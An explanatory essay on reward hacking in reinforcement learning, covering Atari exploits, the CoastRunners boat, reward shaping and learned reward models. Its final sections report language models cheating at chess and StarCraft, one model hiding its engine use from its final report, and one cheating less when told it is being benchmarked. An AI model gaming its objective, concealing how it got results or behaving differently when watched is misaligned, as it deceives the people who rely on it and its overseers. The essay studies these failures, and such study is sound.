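The most common remedy is to treat a lost life as the end of the training episode, as DQN does. In the Road Runner example, dying is then worth 0 instead of 6.0. This works like a penalty equal to all the reward the agent would otherwise have expected to earn after dying.

In Q\*bert the remedy is less dependable, because the agent gets points for the fatal jump itself. In this example, an agent learns action values with γ = 0.99, scores one cube every ten decisions, and has 45 decisions before a new life starts. The table gives the value of each choice, counting one cube as 1.

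| Training setting | Jump with Coily | Keep changing cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards, life ends episode | 1 | 9.5 |
| Clipped rewards, game continues | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Full rewards, life ends episode | 20 | 9.5 |
| Full rewards, game continues | 26.0 | 9.5 |

With full rewards, the agent should jump even if losing a life ends the episode. Clipping the rewards does more to prevent the jump, but only because the agent can no longer learn that Coily is worth as much as 20 cubes. Neither clipping nor ending the episode at a lost life gives the agent a reason to avoid the blinking pyramid, where it keeps scoring without losing a life.

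Ending a training episode when the agent loses a life often helps learning in other games. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) trained DQN agents with and without this rule. In Breakout, the agent with the rule improved much faster, but the agent without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, though its scores fluctuated more. In Seaquest, the agent with the rule was clearly better throughout. They argued that it was hard to imagine a game in which losing a life would be the best policy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues published their Q\*bert result a few months later.

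Roderick and colleagues also named two drawbacks of this rule. The next "episode" starts from wherever the last life ended, such as a half-demolished wall in Breakout, so the agent's own play changes its starting positions. The rule also needs a strong signal that other tasks, such as controlling a robot, may not provide.

The rule can also make agents too cautious. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration* reports that, in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, an agent given a bonus for exploring averaged 142.50 points with the rule and 1,127.05 without it. When sticky actions were off, the reported score was 273.70 in both settings. *Dopamine* attributes such drops in score to a likely cause, the agent's inability to learn the true consequences of losing a life. In most games the player carries on from a similar position, so losing a life may be worthwhile if it gets the player past an obstacle.

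An agent that can lose lives without penalty sometimes does so on purpose. In *First return, then explore*, one version of the Go-Explore agent learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. The researchers stopped this by ending the episode at the first death.

If a game gives negative rewards, the rule can even make dying worth more than staying alive. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that an agent will then try to end the episode as quickly as possible. Suppose an agent loses 0.01 points at every decision and sees no way of scoring. With γ = 0.99, staying alive is worth −1 and dying is worth 0.

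Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because the number of lives is information specific to each game. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested a variant in which the game continues but the learning target treats each lost life as the end of the episode, and concluded that scores with and without this signal are not comparable.

### Penalising death

A fixed penalty for each lost life lets the agent keep learning about what happens afterwards, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. In the Q\*bert example with full rewards, jumping is worth 16.6 cubes more than playing on, so the penalty must be more than about 414 points to make the cycle unprofitable.

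In Road Runner, dying at the end of level one is worth 3.2 more than going on to level two. But a penalty of 3.2 for dying isn't enough, because a weak agent that goes on will soon die in level two and be penalised there as well. If it would die there after 100 decisions, the penalty has to be about 5.0. The penalty also makes level two less attractive, and an agent that avoids level two never gets better at it.

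*Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same problem with a risky skill in Pommerman, a game in which players fight with bombs. An agent that blows itself up during training learns to avoid placing bombs, although it needs them to win.

### Learning from human play

Hester and colleagues had a person play 42 Atari games and used the recordings to train an agent called DQfD. Before the agent plays at all, it trains on the recordings with the usual action-value updates and an additional error term:

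$$J_E = \max_a\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

a<sub>E</sub> is the person's action, and l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The error disappears only when the network values the person's action at least 0.8 above all the others. Afterwards the agent plays for itself, and it keeps the recordings in its memory and continues to train on them.

The Road Runner recordings contained only 5,574 decisions, but with them DQfD outscored the same kind of agent without recordings for the first 36 million steps. After that the two were level, and DQfD finished at 50,200 points. If the other agent used the exploit, DQfD probably did too. The human examples showed it another way to play, but the score still rewarded the same behaviour, and its own experience soon outweighed a few minutes of recordings.

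An agent that only imitated the recordings had no incentive to exploit the game. Its play stayed close to the human examples but lost much of their skill. In Road Runner it scored 8,795, less than half the person's best score. In Q\*bert it scored 5,134 and DQfD scored 21,793, while the person scored between 80,700 and 99,450. Hester and colleagues found that pure imitation did worse than the person in every game.

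DQfD also scaled rewards differently, replacing each reward r with ln(1 + |r|) and keeping its sign. On this scale, luring Coily is worth 1.9 cubes, compared with 20 under raw rewards and 1 under clipped rewards. Luring Coily still earns more than a cube, but the agent has less reason to give up a life for it than it would under raw rewards.

### Is exploiting a bug a failure?

For people who want the highest possible score, a bug like the one the agent found in Q\*bert is a discovery. Many players would disagree with MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating*, which treated the Q\*bert results as underhanded tricks. FujiSkunk described two ways of getting unlimited points in the game, and gsampson35 went to some trouble to repeat the agent's method. The Atari Compendium, a collectors' reference, now lists the "glitched pyramid" among the game's bugs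 and credits the three researchers with finding it.

The agent had no goal besides score either, since Chrabaszcz and colleagues selected networks by score. In its best games, it scored about ten times as much as the person in Hester and colleagues' study. A perfect learner with the same objective would also use the bug, and more reliably. But a human record-seeker knows how the game is supposed to work and chooses to depart from it, while the evolution strategy kept whatever scored well and had nothing in its training to distinguish bugs from intended rules.

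The result is a failure if the score is meant to measure how well an agent plays Q\*bert. An average of 263,242 suggests expert play, but this network usually scored very little, and it never left the first level in its million-point games. Machado and colleagues warn more generally that a score is not necessarily a sign of progress, because agents can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore the main goal.

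The right correction depends on where the fault lies. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, though they call the boundary fuzzy. A flawed reward usually needs to be changed, and a flawed environment usually needs a repair to the game. The blinking pyramid is a fault in the game, and if ChildOfCv is right, a programmer could fix it by protecting one byte of memory. Luring Coily earns points the game's makers intended to award, so the researcher would have to change how losing a life affects the reward. In Road Runner, the agent's weakness in level two is part of the cause, and it would have much less to gain from dying if it learned to play that level well.

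## CoastRunners: circling for points instead of finishing the race

In Q\*bert and Road Runner, agents repeated a high-scoring stretch of play by giving up a life each time. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a loop it could repeat for points without losing a life, and it drove round that loop instead of finishing the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the experiment in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

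### What the boat did

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a well-driven race.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

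An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the three targets are worth 600 points together and each reappears ten seconds after the boat hits it. A lap of ten seconds earns 60 points a second, and a lap of 11 seconds earns 55. A boat that takes nine seconds arrives too early, finds no targets, and scores only on every second lap, which earns 33 points a second. Arriving a second early therefore loses almost half the points, far more than arriving a second late. The agent had learned to time its laps accurately, but in pursuit of a goal that OpenAI had not intended.

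The game also kept running while the agent chose its actions. OpenAI was using its own platform, described in OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), where an agent sees the pixels of a screen and presses keys. The delay between an event and the agent's response ranged from about 40 milliseconds on a single machine to 150 over the internet. In the invented example, an agent that arrived 150 milliseconds late on every lap would lose about 1.5 per cent of the points.

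### When circling beats finishing

A loop worth R points every T seconds earns about RH/T points in an episode of H seconds. A race ends, so its total F is finite. Circling earns more once

$$H > \frac{F\,T}{R}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good run over the whole course earns 10,000 points in 120 seconds, or 83 points a second. The loop earns only 60 points a second, but the boat can keep circling until the episode ends. After 167 seconds, the circling boat is ahead, and after 200 seconds it leads by 20 per cent. The size of the lead depends on the length of the episode, which Clark and Amodei do not give.

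If there is a time limit, the agent can earn even more by circling first and racing at the end. In 300 seconds, circling alone earns 18,000 points, while circling for 180 seconds and then completing the course earns 20,800. If there is no limit, the agent earns the most by never finishing. But if a new race begins immediately and its points count towards the same return, finishing no longer stops the agent from earning points. With these numbers, it should then race repeatedly, because the course earns more points per second than circling.

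Discounting shifts the break-even point too. Let c be the points per decision on the course, l the points per decision on the loop, and n the number of decisions left until the finish. If the points arrive evenly, the two choices are worth

$$Q(\text{race}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}, \qquad Q(\text{circle}) = \frac{l}{1-\gamma}$$

and circling forever is better when l is greater than c(1 − γ<sup>n</sup>). At 15 decisions a second, the example has c = 5.56, l = 4 and n = 1,800.

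| Discount factor γ | Value of the race | Value of circling forever | Shortest episode in which circling wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | unlimited | 167 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 9,152 | 40,000 | 173 seconds |
| 0.9995 | 6,595 | 8,000 | 232 seconds |
| 0.999 | 4,638 | 4,000 | none |
| 0.99 | 556 | 400 | none |

The break-even discount factor is about 0.9993. Below it, the agent gives so little weight to the time after the race that, from the starting line, it prefers the course, which earns points at a higher rate than the loop. The choice can reverse near the finish. With γ = 0.99 and less than 8.4 seconds of racing left, the agent would do better to turn away from the finish line if a similar loop were within reach.

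A loop that gives more reward per second than the course also gives a higher discounted return, whatever the discount factor. So if OpenAI used the common value of 0.99, then probably either the lagoon gave more reward per second than the rest of the course, or the agent had never learned to drive the rest well enough to compare the two.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

A similar loop had appeared in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Their reward for riding towards the goal is an example of reward shaping, which adds extra rewards along the way so that the agent learns faster.

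A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such bonuses safely. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With γ = 1, the bonus for each step equals the change in potential, so a step backwards subtracts exactly what the step forwards added. The bonuses around a closed loop add up to zero because the boat or bicycle ends at the same potential it started with.

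The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) use a bicycle example that also works with three states. The bicycle can ride from A to B to C, and from C either to the goal, for 100 points, or back to A. Every step except the one to the goal subtracts 1 point. The table compares a bonus of 3 for each step forward with a potential-based bonus, where Φ is 0 at A, 3 at B and 6 at C, and γ is 1.

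| Step | Reward without bonus | With 3 points for riding forward | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| B to C | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| C to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| Whole lap | −3 | +3 | −3 |

With the simple bonus, each extra lap before the goal earns 3 points, so the agent always gains by postponing the goal. The potential-based bonus still gives the agent +2 for each step in the right direction, but the agent loses 3 points per lap, the same as with no bonus.

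The method also works with discounting. If γ is 0.99, the three bonuses are 2.97, 2.94 and −6. Counting each with its delay gives 2.97 + 0.99 × 2.94 − 0.99<sup>2</sup> × 6, which is 0. For a lap that starts at B or C the sum is not exactly 0, but over the agent's whole future nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each later state adds its potential when the agent arrives and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. Only the potential of the first state remains, and the agent can't change that by anything it does. The new action values are therefore

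$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The program subtracts the same number from every action in a state, so the best action stays the best.

Under the theorem, a policy is optimal with the bonuses exactly when it is optimal without them. This holds for any choice of Φ, even a poor one. Klassen adds that a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal, since the values of all policies shift by the same amount. Without discounting, the theorem holds only if every policy eventually reaches an end state that yields no further reward and has a potential of 0.

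The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. A potential equal to the true value of each state would make learning easy, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent. In practice, designers use estimates, such as the distance to the goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot and found that learning was only marginally faster than with ordinary shaping, though the size of the bonuses needed less careful tuning.

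### Why this would not have stopped the boat

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses CoastRunners as its example of reward shaping that goes wrong because it is not potential-based. It describes the points for targets as a shaping reward on the way to finishing the race. In OpenAI's account, however, the points were the score itself, and there was no separate reward for progress for them to distort.

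The difference matters because, under the theorem, whichever policy was best for the original reward remains the best. If OpenAI had kept the target points and added a potential-based bonus for progress along the course, the bonuses would cancel over each lap of the lagoon, since the boat returns to the same place, and the lap would still be worth 600 points. Circling would therefore still be the best policy if it was the best before.

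To stop the circling, OpenAI would have had to change the points given for targets. It could have replaced them with a reward for finishing, plus a shaping reward that used progress along the course as its potential. Giving points for each target only once would also have removed the loop, though the network would then have needed information about which targets the boat had already hit.

Changing the reward is simple for one game but laborious for many. Universe's first release contained 1,000 Flash games, and only 100 of them had a reward. Because each game stores its data differently, OpenAI trained a separate network to read the score from the screen. Rewarding progress would probably have required working out how to measure it in each game, for example by locating the boat on its course in CoastRunners.

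### The remedies OpenAI suggested

Clark and Amodei proposed three research directions but don't report trying any of them on CoastRunners. In one, an agent could learn by imitating people instead of pursuing a score. Since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race, the agent would too. This should work as long as the agent only imitates. But OpenAI also describes using human examples to give an agent a sensible start and then switching to the game's own reward. In CoastRunners, that switch would bring back the incentive to circle. Similarly, a few minutes of human play did not remove the reward for dying in Road Runner.

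People could also judge the agent's play. A person watching the boat go round would see at once that something was wrong, and Clark and Amodei thought that very little feedback of this kind might have been enough. But an agent may learn to please the judge rather than do the task. Krakovna and colleagues describe one that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object.

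The last proposal was to train the agent on many similar games so that it could infer a common-sense goal, which in most racing games is to finish. OpenAI itself warned that an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much. It also warned that if a neural network does the inferring, it might assign high rewards to odd situations that correspond to no sensible goal.

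### Where the fault lay

The agent was trained to raise its score, and circling earned it more points than the normal course allows. A perfect learner that did not discount future rewards would therefore not have driven a normal race either. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that such behaviour comes from a wrong description of the task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that the circling is even a good sign for someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given reward.

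OpenAI's own account is less consistent. In the title of their post, Clark and Amodei blame the reward function, but they also write that learning algorithms can "break" in surprising ways, and they call for algorithms that don't try to subvert their environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which the post recommends for further reading, lists a wrong objective function as one source of accidents.

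On the view that only the reward is at fault, designers have to describe tasks better. Krakovna and colleagues expect this to become more important as algorithms improve, because a weak learner may never find an intricate loop that a strong one will. But designers can't foresee every loop, which is a reason to want agents that consider what the designer probably meant. The three remedies all aim at that, although a better reward would have been enough in CoastRunners.

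### The same fault in language models

Teachers now use the boat as a standard example. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) asks students how to detect such behaviour in real uses of reinforcement learning, and what they can learn from the boat about self-driving cars and robots. Researchers usually call the behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming, and most of their recent examples come from language models.

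Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a review of this research, write the true objective as r\* and the measurable substitute as r̃. The difference between them is the proxy gap:

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

Here x is the situation and y is what the model does. For the boat, r̃ is the points and r\* is how well it races. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that score well on r̃ and badly on r\*. The review's examples range from long-winded or flattering answers to rewriting the tests that check a program. Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking is an inevitable result of reducing complex aims to a simple score and then optimising hard, rather than an algorithmic error. "Inevitable" is too strong for a boat race, where a designer could simply reward finishing, though it may fit tasks such as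 being helpful or truthful.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a miniature boat race on a ring of eight squares, four of them marked with arrows. Entering an arrow square in the clockwise direction earns 3 points, and every step subtracts 1. A full lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps. Stepping onto one arrow square and back earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps, so both strategies earn half a point per step.

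Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of this race, with 50 steps per episode, without explaining the goal. GPT-5-mini, a small and now old model, ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, even though its reasoning described this pattern. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps. On a hidden measure of progress around the ring, it scored 48.4 and GPT-5-mini scored 12.7. Another version of the Qwen model scored −9.1. When the researchers told it to complete laps, its score rose to 22.0, still below that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

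The researchers then trained smaller models on the visible reward. Those with 7 and 14 billion weights settled on stepping back and forth, which earned a reward of about 22 with hidden progress near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the models never tried full laps. But the model that drove laps had earned a visible reward of only 24.1, and under the rules above either method can earn about 25 in 50 steps, so even a model that had explored everything would have had almost no reason to prefer laps.

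### Asking a model to show its own ability

The most capable models can find loopholes in a task without being trained on it. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine that plays far better than any person. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 often cheated unprompted, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work. In October 2026, Lane reported in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tried to use a bot written by a person. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026), this happened during a tournament, and people disagreed about whether it was rule-breaking or resourcefulness.

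In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested how much a model's behavior depends on the wording of its prompt. The prompt told Astra that the test would measure "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs, and that only a win would score. Astra could access a chess engine, and nothing in the prompt prohibited using it. Astra used the engine to choose its moves in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition, which said that the judgements and decisions must come from the model's own thinking. With this change, Astra played five games without the engine and lost all of them.

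Five games is a small sample, since even if Astra still used the engine 45 per cent of the time, it would go five games without it about once in 20 tries. The change from 20 out of 20 is still too large to be chance, and further tests support it. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning", without any definition, reduced engine use to one game in ten. The starting rate is less certain, because Astra used the engine in only three of ten games in echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a small pilot with a different set-up.

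The chess test resembles CoastRunners because both scores left out something that the people who set the task had assumed. CoastRunners gave points for hitting targets but none for finishing the race, and the chess test gave a point for a win however the model chose its moves.

The boat agent, however, had no access to the assumption. It received only pictures and points, so it could not be told about the race in words. Its training could only push it towards more points, and it learned to circle because circling earned them. Astra, by contrast, received its task in words and got no reward during the test. Once the wording was clear, it gave up the engine and accepted a score of 0. Hoang argues that Astra had therefore misread an ambiguous instruction rather than knowingly broken a rule.

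In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The line did not make the task any clearer, so an ambiguous instruction can't explain the drop. The result, which peralice calls tentative, suggests that this model sometimes cheats when it could have recognised that it shouldn't.

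Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt to find short wordings that worked. Brendan Long objected in a reply that someone who relies on a model has to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. OpenAI had the same difficulty with the boat, since the score looked like a sensible reward until the agent began to circle.

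## Montezuma's Revenge: waiting beside the goal, and a key that came back

The CoastRunners boat circled for points because the game's score did not reward racing. People can instead show an agent what they want by playing the game themselves and judging how the agent plays. In 2018 researchers tried this on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and locked doors. In one test, the agent climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there. The same year, another group trained an agent on the game's real score, and it used a key that unexpectedly reappeared.

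### Why random play almost never scores

The player controls an explorer in an Aztec temple. *Submission #6398* (Lobsterzelda, 2019), the notes to a very fast run made with an emulator, describes the rules. Monsters, laser gates, lava and falls kill the explorer. Keys open doors, and the aim is to reach a treasure room, where the player has a few seconds to collect treasure before dropping into the next of three levels.

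The first reward is a key in the first room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018) point out in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that the chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of getting through each part. If each of the five parts had a one in ten chance, random play would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. They report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, which is about nine hours of play at 15 decisions a second.

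After taking the key, the player has to go back and open one of two doors near the start. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, a DQN agent with a bonus for exploring had seen 15 of the first level's 24 rooms after 50 million frames, while one without the bonus had seen two. Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer agent, which uses multi-step skills, made some of its largest gains in this game and in Private Eye, a detective game with similarly rare rewards.

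### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without a game score. People compared short clips of an agent's play, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The agent then learned from the model's rewards. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added recordings of expert play because comparisons alone brought no progress in Montezuma's Revenge.

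Their agent used DQfD, Hester and colleagues' method for learning from human games. It first imitated five recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge, with scores between 32,300 and 34,900, and then played on its own. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score to keep it out of both networks' input.

Each clip lasted 25 decisions, or 1.7 seconds. The annotator chose the better of two clips or called them equally good. The reward model gives a number r̂(o) to each observation o, a stack of four frames. It predicts the annotator's choice between clips σ<sup>1</sup> and σ<sup>2</sup> from the sums of these numbers:

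$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_{o\in\sigma^1}\hat r(o)}{\exp\sum_{o\in\sigma^1}\hat r(o)+\exp\sum_{o\in\sigma^2}\hat r(o)}$$

If the model's rewards add up to 2 for one clip and 1 for the other, it predicts a 73 per cent chance that the annotator will choose the first. Elo ratings predict the result of a chess game in the same way. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability it gives to the annotator's actual choices, by reducing −log P̂ for the chosen clip. When the annotator calls the clips equal, training pushes the prediction towards 50 per cent.

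A comparison records which clip an annotator prefers, but not by how much. The annotator gives the same answer when choosing 11 points over 10 as when choosing 100 over 10, so the model can learn the sizes of rewards only from many overlapping comparisons.

A full run used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of an annotator's time, and covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's 50 million decisions. In most runs the annotator was a program that chose the clip with more game points. Using a program let the researchers run many experiments and check the learned rewards against the true ones. In some runs the researchers also added pairs automatically, always marking the expert's clip as better than the agent's.

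### Waiting at the top of the ladder

Normally the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. Ibarz and colleagues also took finished reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained agents on them from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, these agents did much worse than agents whose reward model was still learning. As they trained, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

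*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that climbed the ladder leading to the key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In the paper's Private Eye example, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed, so the model probably rewarded nearly catching him as well.

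Ibarz and colleagues attribute this behaviour to imprecise timing in the learned rewards. The formula uses only the sum of predicted rewards over a clip, so a comparison doesn't show which moment earned the points. Suppose the agent spends ten decisions at the top of the ladder before it takes the key. A model that gives 1 for taking the key predicts the same sum as one that gives 0.1 for each of the ten ladder screens. Their predictions differ only on clips that show the ladder without the key. The researchers also penalised the squares of the predicted rewards to keep the model from fitting its few examples too closely. That penalty favours spreading the reward out, because the square of a single reward of 1 is 1, while the squares of ten rewards of 0.1 add up to 0.1.

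With the spread-out reward and the discount factor of 0.99 that the agents used, staying on the ladder forever is worth

$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.99} = 10$$

Taking the key ends these rewards, so even a perfect learner would wait on the ladder unless the rest of the game is worth more than 10.

The annotator can correct this mistake by continuing to compare clips. A clip of the agent waiting for 25 decisions has a predicted reward sum of 2.5, and a clip of it taking the key has a sum of 1. At those values, the model predicts an 18 per cent chance that the annotator will choose the key clip. The annotator chooses it anyway, and training lowers the reward for the ladder. The annotator also sees more of these waiting clips as the agent spends more time waiting.

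Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. When the models were updated, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, and then recovered. Christiano and colleagues had also found that continued feedback kept agents from exploiting the learned reward. But feedback prevents exploitation only if the annotator can see that the agent is making no progress. A program that counts points can always detect this, but a person who sees 1.7 seconds of an agent on a ladder may think it is about to take the key.

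### When people reward the way to a goal

Ibarz and colleagues repeated some runs with human annotators in place of the program, and the results in Montezuma's Revenge were clearly worse. This was partly because people made simple mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. The game doesn't deduct points for dying, and Lobsterzelda even lets the explorer die five times to save time, but people also marked down clips in which the explorer died, and the agent became passive.

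The annotators also tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

Marklund and colleagues give a general account of such failures. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. Climbing the ladder is an instrumental goal, and a reward that treats it as a terminal goal can make an agent repeat it forever.

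Their example has three states. At the goal, the agent earns 20 points (they write M for this number) and then has to travel back. Each step of the return journey earns 0 and has a probability ε of bringing the agent to the ladder, so the journey takes 1/ε steps on average. On the ladder, the agent can stay or go on to the goal, and every step there costs it 1 point. Now suppose a learned reward is correct everywhere except on the ladder, where it gives +1 instead of −1. Staying earns 1 per step under this reward, while going on to the goal each time earns an average of

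$$\frac{1+20}{1/\varepsilon+2}$$

Staying is better once the return journey takes more than 19 steps. The table gives the average reward per step.

| Length of return journey | Learned reward: stay | Learned reward: go on | True reward: stay | True reward: go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1 | 1.75 | −1 | 1.58 |
| 19 steps | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.90 |
| 100 steps | 1 | 0.21 | −1 | 0.19 |

When the return journey takes 100 steps, the best policy under the learned reward is the worst possible policy under the true reward, even though the learned reward still values the goal 20 times as highly as the ladder. This failure requires a valuable state that the agent can't visit often and a useful but unrewarding state where it can stay indefinitely.

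Marklund and colleagues also prove that a slight confusion is enough. Let V be the value of a state, roughly how much more reward than average the future holds from there. Up to a change of scale and an added constant, the learned reward is

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where r is the true reward and β measures how far the learned reward confuses the two. For any β above 0, the agent gets stuck if the goal is valuable enough and the return journey long enough. With β = 0.1, their proof guarantees this when the goal is worth more than 900 points and the return journey takes more than 30 steps on average.

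People's choices can produce this mixture. Someone comparing two clips may consider where each clip ends as well as what happens in it, but the formula for training the reward model counts only what happens. Marklund and colleagues show that, given enough data, the model learns V instead of r if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state.

This account fits the human annotators well, but not the program, which counted only the points in each clip. For rewards learned from the program's choices, imprecise timing is the better explanation. The account partly fits the automatic pairs, because they favoured whatever the expert was doing, including climbing ladders.

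Marklund and colleagues also simplify the game by writing that it ends once the agent completes the key's level. The first key only opens a door, and two more levels follow the first. Their argument still applies as long as the agent can't collect the key often. They acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be such a neat mixture.

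The potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell avoid the problem because they reward the agent only for climbing the ladder. If the top of the ladder has a potential of Φ, each decision the agent spends there adds (γ − 1)Φ, which is slightly negative when Φ is positive. A reward model that gives the agent V at every step rewards it repeatedly for the same climb.

### Training backwards from one game

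Salimans and Chen kept the real score and made the first key easier to find. They recorded one game with a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. The game lasted about 15 minutes and scored 71,500 points, less than a tenth of what expert players report.

The agent's first training games began near the end of this recording. It learned with PPO to score as many points as possible from there. Whenever at least 20 per cent of its games matched or beat the recording's score from the same point, the program moved the starting point back a little, repeating this until the agent was playing from the beginning. The agent began right in front of the first key and needed a single jump to reach it. Later it began halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope.

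A toy problem shows how much this reduces the number of presses needed. An agent has to press the correct one of two buttons N times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Random play needs on the order of 2<sup>N</sup> presses to reach the reward, or about a million for N = 20. If the agent instead starts one press from the reward, and the starting point then moves back one press at a time, it has only one new press to learn at each of the N starting points. Reaching the reward from each one takes up to N presses, so the total is on the order of N<sup>2</sup>, or 400 for N = 20.

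*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) had already started games from points in human play, but it did not move the starting point from the end of that play towards the beginning. Salimans and Chen found that this order was vital.

Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames. The agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes of play, more than any earlier published result. Adding up to 30 idle steps at the start barely lowered its score, so it had not simply memorised the button presses. But its average score fell to 10,000 with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) also reports that some training runs never learned to play the whole game.

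### The key that came back

The agent beat the recording by collecting more diamonds. It also took a different route nearly nine minutes into the game because a key had reappeared.

In OpenAI's published code, *atari-reset* (2018), the researchers wrote that the agent had learned to exploit "a flaw in the emulator". In their paper, published that December, they instead called the key's return a feature of the game that they hadn't known about, and explained that enough time had passed for the key to reappear. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) supports the paper's explanation, at least for the key in the first room, reporting that this key comes back after a delay. The popular story that the agent broke the emulator is therefore probably wrong.

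Even if the emulator had been at fault, training on the true score would not have discouraged the agent from using the key. The score counts points however the agent gets them, and the 20 per cent test only compares scores, so a route that depends on a fault passes as easily as one the game's makers intended. With the frozen reward models, the researchers could see that something was wrong because the predicted reward rose while the game score fell. When an agent is trained on the score itself, its reward and score rise together, so someone has to watch it play to notice a problem.

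*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a more important fault in this game, a "treasure room curse" that lets the player stay in the treasure room and collect points without end. The paper's search method, which returns to promising earlier positions and explores from there, exploited this fault in 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level. A perfect learner would exploit it too, as it would the blinking pyramid in Q\*bert.

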